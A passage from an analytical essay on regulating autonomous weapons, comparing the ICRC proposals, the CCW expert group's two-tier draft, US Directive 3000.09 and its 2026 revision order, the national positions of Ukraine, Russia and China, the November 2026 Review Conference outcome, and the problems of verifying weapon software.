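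The ICRC would permit the rest with restrictions. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Their users would have to limit the area, duration and scale of the attacks, keep the weapons away from civilians, and make sure a person could supervise them and intervene in time.

The ICRC's rule would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature. A tank meets that test, but a requisitioned lorry is a lawful target only while soldiers use it, so an autonomous weapon could not attack lorries at all. Armies would give up many lawful targets to protect civilians who drive the same models.

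The table compares these rules with others that states apply or have discussed.

| Rule | Risk it addresses | What it leaves open | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Recognition errors that nobody foresaw | How predictable is predictable enough | Test results, if the state shares them |
| Ban on targeting people | Attacks on civilians and on wounded or surrendering soldiers | Attacks on vehicles with people inside | Little before an attack; recovered software afterward |
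| Limits on targets, area and time | Encounters with civilian objects | Errors inside the limits | Launch orders and flight records, if they survive |
| Supervision with a way to stop the weapon | Mistakes that become apparent in flight | Attacks too fast for a person to assess | Whether the weapon has a working link |
| Testing and senior approval | Frequent failures and careless fielding | Conditions that nobody tested | Whether a procedure exists |
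| A person approves each strike | Attacks on targets nobody has looked at | Hasty approval | Little, since the same drone can work either way |

The quadcopters near Bakhmut, which reportedly attacked everything in their area without a radio link, would have violated nearly every part of the ICRC's proposal. The Zaporizhzhia drone shows why a ban on targeting people isn't enough. If Ukrainian investigators are right, its software looked for propane tanks and nobody could contact the drone in flight. The ban would not have covered it, but the limit on target types and the requirement for supervision would have. The proposal would still allow a ship's gun that fires at missiles.

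The ban on unpredictable weapons is the hardest part to apply, because testers can measure a detector's error rate but cannot foresee its individual mistakes. A treaty that required users to foresee every strike would rule out almost all AI-enabled autonomous weapons. But if a measured error rate were enough, a developer could pass by testing the weapon in terrain unlike the terrain where it will be used. States would therefore have to agree on what evidence shows that a weapon is predictable, and which conditions of use that evidence covers.

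### The two-tier text from Geneva

In 2023 the members of the CCW told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). The group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, put forward a draft in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. The group agreed on the final version in early September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had accepted the text, which was not yet public.

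The group's drafts followed a two-tier approach. One tier prohibits weapons that nobody could use in line with international humanitarian law, for instance because they are inherently indiscriminate. The other requires "context-appropriate human judgment and control" over all other autonomous weapons. The drafts listed ways to exercise that control, including limits on target types, area and duration. In September 2025, delegates were still arguing about what the phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

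The prohibited tier changes little, because the law already forbids such weapons. The ICRC's bans would also cover weapons that an army could sometimes use lawfully, such as a drone that hunts soldiers along a stretch of trenches with no civilians. After consultations in January 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) noted that the draft lacked language on predictability and reliability. One participant called for a ban on unpredictable systems.

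The definition matters as much as the prohibitions. The expert group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. "Combination" is useful because it could cover a program in a data centre together with the simple drones it directs. CSIS wants the American definition to cover such arrangements too.

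The word "identify" could create a loophole because it adds a condition that the American and ICRC definitions lack. Those require only that the weapon select and engage targets. A government might argue that its operators had already identified the target when they chose the category "petrol station", and that the text therefore did not cover the drone.

The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in September that the United States and Russia had weakened the draft, which no longer required a person to check the target before a strike (*США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ*, 2026). If that requirement meant checking each individual target, it would have amounted to a ban, because a weapon is not autonomous if a person approves every target. Without the requirement, the lower tier still allows weapons that choose their own targets.

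The remaining wording can also mean different things to different governments. According to a United Nations transcript of the September session, Türkiye stated for the record that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" for Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO, which are just as flexible. None of these phrases specifies whether a supervisor needs a second or a minute for each drone.

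### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) focuses on how the Pentagon builds and approves weapons. It does not prohibit any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The directive's central rule is that designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this judgment requires a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, but not to control it manually. Once deployed, the weapon can operate by itself. The directive contains no general requirement that a person approve each strike.

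Testing has to be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. It should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or get further input from an operator. Losing its link does not by itself trigger this rule, so a drone that is out of contact may continue to select targets within the intended time and area. If it cannot finish its attacks within those limits, it would have to break off, because it cannot reach an operator.

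The directive gives no maximum error rate. It calls for designers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and states that this does not require avoiding all engagements. An under secretary is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Different weapons need different thresholds, but without published numbers, outsiders cannot tell how much risk the Pentagon accepts.

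#### Senior review and its exceptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for fielding.

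Before development, reviewers check whether the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to non-targets. Before fielding, they check the test results, the operators' training and the legal review. A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. Retraining can therefore trigger a review, but only if somebody decides that the new model differs substantially from the old one.

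Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, which gives manufacturers a reason to describe their weapons as semi-autonomous. Just Security argues that the Pentagon should tighten the directive's definitions in its pending update, without overhauling it.

The directive also exempts from senior review some supervised weapons that attack objects, including those that defend bases and crewed ships against fast or massed attacks. These weapons must still pass tests. The exemption makes sense for a gun like Phalanx, but the Patriots that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were also supervised defensive weapons, which suggests that a defensive purpose doesn't make a weapon safe.

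A weapon that seeks out people and uses lethal force against them must go through the review, because none of the exemptions covers it. The directive does not ban such a weapon. The officials could approve it for use in a place without civilians, whereas the ICRC would prohibit it everywhere.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver does not remove the duties to test a weapon and review its legality, because those appear in other parts of the directive. The Emerging Technology Observatory summarises a legislative provision for notifying Congress of any waiver within 30 days and explaining the reasons for it and how long it is expected to last. That would help Congress find out if the Pentagon was using the emergency waiver routinely.

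### A revision ordered within 90 days

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), ties the update to a broader policy of adopting military AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Under the policy, no company should be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on.

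The memorandum could lead to stricter or looser rules. It calls for military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has flown out of contact, so a strict reading would restrict such weapons more than the 2023 directive does. But "as needed" allows a looser reading, and the memorandum does not mention human judgment in the use of force.

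#### Gallego's objections

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that an update that significantly reduced safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. For comparison, Breaking Defense had reported details of the previous revision about eight months before the Pentagon issued it, and an official had said then that the directive's basic approach was sound.

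His most original argument concerns American bases abroad. If an autonomous weapon killed people in a host country, the country's government could restrict or end American access. An enemy therefore has a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into attacking civilians. Testers would have to look for inputs that make the weapon attack the wrong people as well as inputs that make it miss.

Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon unit, had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) was the first to report on the letter. Gallego was criticising a text that nobody had yet seen, so his objections apply only if the update weakens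 the tests, the reviews or the role of human judgment. His questions are still reasonable to ask before a rewrite.

#### Whether the Pentagon issued it

As of early December 2026, no reliable public report confirms that the Pentagon has issued the revised directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update without announcing it, in which case the changes are not publicly known. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes plans for a new headquarters to start operating by October 2027 but does not mention a revised directive.

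Congress has considered putting some of the rules into law, which would make them harder for a defence secretary to change. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill does not explain what that judgment would look like. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. These requirements are more useful because they would give people outside the Pentagon some evidence about how the weapons perform.

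The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Software that only proposes targets could then come under the same policy as the weapons that attack them.

### Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine's stated policy is that people make the final decision to attack, but this is hard to reconcile with its tests in Crimea of drones that choose their targets. The tests may not have broken its reported ban on fully autonomous targeting of people if the drones attacked only equipment. Officials have discussed loosening the rules, so the policy may change before the war ends.

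Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough to regulate autonomous weapons. In papers for the CCW group, it has accepted that people should keep control of these weapons, but says each state should choose the form of control and direct control need not be the only option. An operator who chooses a petrol station as the target and launches a drone without a radio link might satisfy that standard.

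China supports only a narrow ban on autonomous weapons. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A Chinese paper for the CCW that year listed five features of such weapons: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout the task, cannot be stopped, have indiscriminate effects, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, one with an abort button would fall outside the definition, even if the operator had only a second to press it. So would a drone with a fixed detector, because it does not learn during its mission.

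### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for opening treaty talks grew quickly in the year before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. In September 2025, 42 states told the expert group that its draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states, 66 of them CCW members. During the conference, the coalition counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. This last figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because it includes governments with a weaker commitment.

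The CCW decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented the 128 member states from authorising treaty negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs the technology. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol.

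On 21 November the conference reached a compromise. The expert group will draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only at the end whether it is legally binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

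Both reactions are fair. The group previously had to produce only elements of an instrument, so a mandate to draft the instrument itself is progress. But leaving its legal force open affects what governments write. A state may accept strict wording because it expects the text to remain voluntary, then demand changes if others want to make it binding. In September Türkiye said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, so some resistance to a binding text will continue into the drafting.

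Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States did this with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, after talks in the CCW produced only weaker rules. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia voting against. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could be stricter, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join.

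### A ban, regulation or existing law

Supporters of a ban argue that a simple prohibition is easier to apply than a rule that depends on context. If engineers may not build a weapon that selects people as targets, they do not need to work out whether human judgment was "appropriate". A ban can also come before a weapon is widely used, as it did in 1995, when CCW members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently.

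But armies had less reason to want blinding lasers than Ukraine and Russia have to want drones that work through jamming. The mine treaty is the more worrying comparison. It helped get most governments to give up a common weapon, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left, citing the threat from Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably face the same pressure and be weakest among states that expect to fight.

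Regulation can follow the risk more closely by allowing a long search at sea and a short one on a closed road, while forbidding both over a town. But someone has to turn "context-appropriate" into numerical limits, and an army at war has a strong incentive to choose loose ones. A treaty could set outer limits, such as requiring any search for a mobile target to end within an hour of the last sighting, and let armies set stricter ones.

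The case for relying on existing law is that it already binds every army and covers every weapon. If the operators in Zaporizhzhia knowingly chose a civilian petrol station, they broke the law, and another treaty would probably not have stopped them. Existing law is less helpful to commanders who want to obey it. It requires feasible precautions, but commanders cannot tell from it whether a three-hour search is too long. Because Article 36 weapons reviews are secret, one army cannot learn from how another answered that question. Common limits would help these commanders even if hostile states ignored the limits.

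#### Verifying software

Any rule about autonomy is hard to verify, because the difference between a permitted weapon and a forbidden one can be a software setting. Inspectors under nuclear arms treaties could count missiles, but they cannot identify autonomous drones by looking at them, since the same aircraft can wait for an operator's approval one day and choose its own targets the next. A ban on targeting people is also hard to verify if the detector already has a "soldier" class and the rule only requires the army to disable it.

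If an army secretly installs forbidden software on 1% of its drones, inspectors who examine 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one drone with the software, provided they can read the code and recognise what it does. But technicians could install the software on the other 99% hours after the inspection. States would also resist showing rivals the code that steers their weapons.

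In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who work on arms control, proposed a way to check attacks despite some of this secrecy. An army would keep a sealed record of each attack and give a treaty body only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the record. Changing the record afterward would produce a different hash. If other states later questioned an attack, the army could open the record and the treaty body could check that nobody had altered it. This protects military secrets, but it can't prove that the army recorded every attack or that its records were true when it made them.

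Some limits can be checked by examining the weapon. Inspectors can see how many munitions a drone carries and test whether its fuse disarms when the battery runs out. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia noticed that the drones had no antennas. A treaty could require armed drones to carry a working link, and anyone who recovered a wreck could check for one. But an antenna does not show that an operator was using the link. A broad version of the rule would also outlaw homing missiles that nobody can call back after launch.

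A treaty with weak verification still has some value, because governments also obey rules to keep the support of allies, suppliers and their own lawyers. Existing law has no inspectors for autonomous weapons either, so weak verification is not a reason to prefer it to a treaty. But weak verification does limit how much a government should rely on a rival's promise. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspections, and then ran a large secret programme for years.

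#### Weapons that go out of contact

These rules differ most on weapons that lose their communications link after launch. Existing law permits such a weapon if the commander could judge the whole attack beforehand. The 2023 directive allows it to keep selecting targets within its intended area and time. Under the CCW drafts, the answer depends on what "control" means, and Türkiye does not take it to mean constant control. The ICRC's proposal would rule out most such weapons because it requires supervision and timely intervention.

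A narrower rule could let a weapon that loses its link finish attacking a target that a person has already chosen, but forbid it to look for new ones. The weapon would keep most of its protection against jamming. Inspectors could not confirm that a drone followed the rule just by looking at it, but they could jam one on a test range and watch what it does. After an attack, investigators who recovered an unexploded drone could check whether its code followed the rule, if the army that built it had left the code unencrypted.
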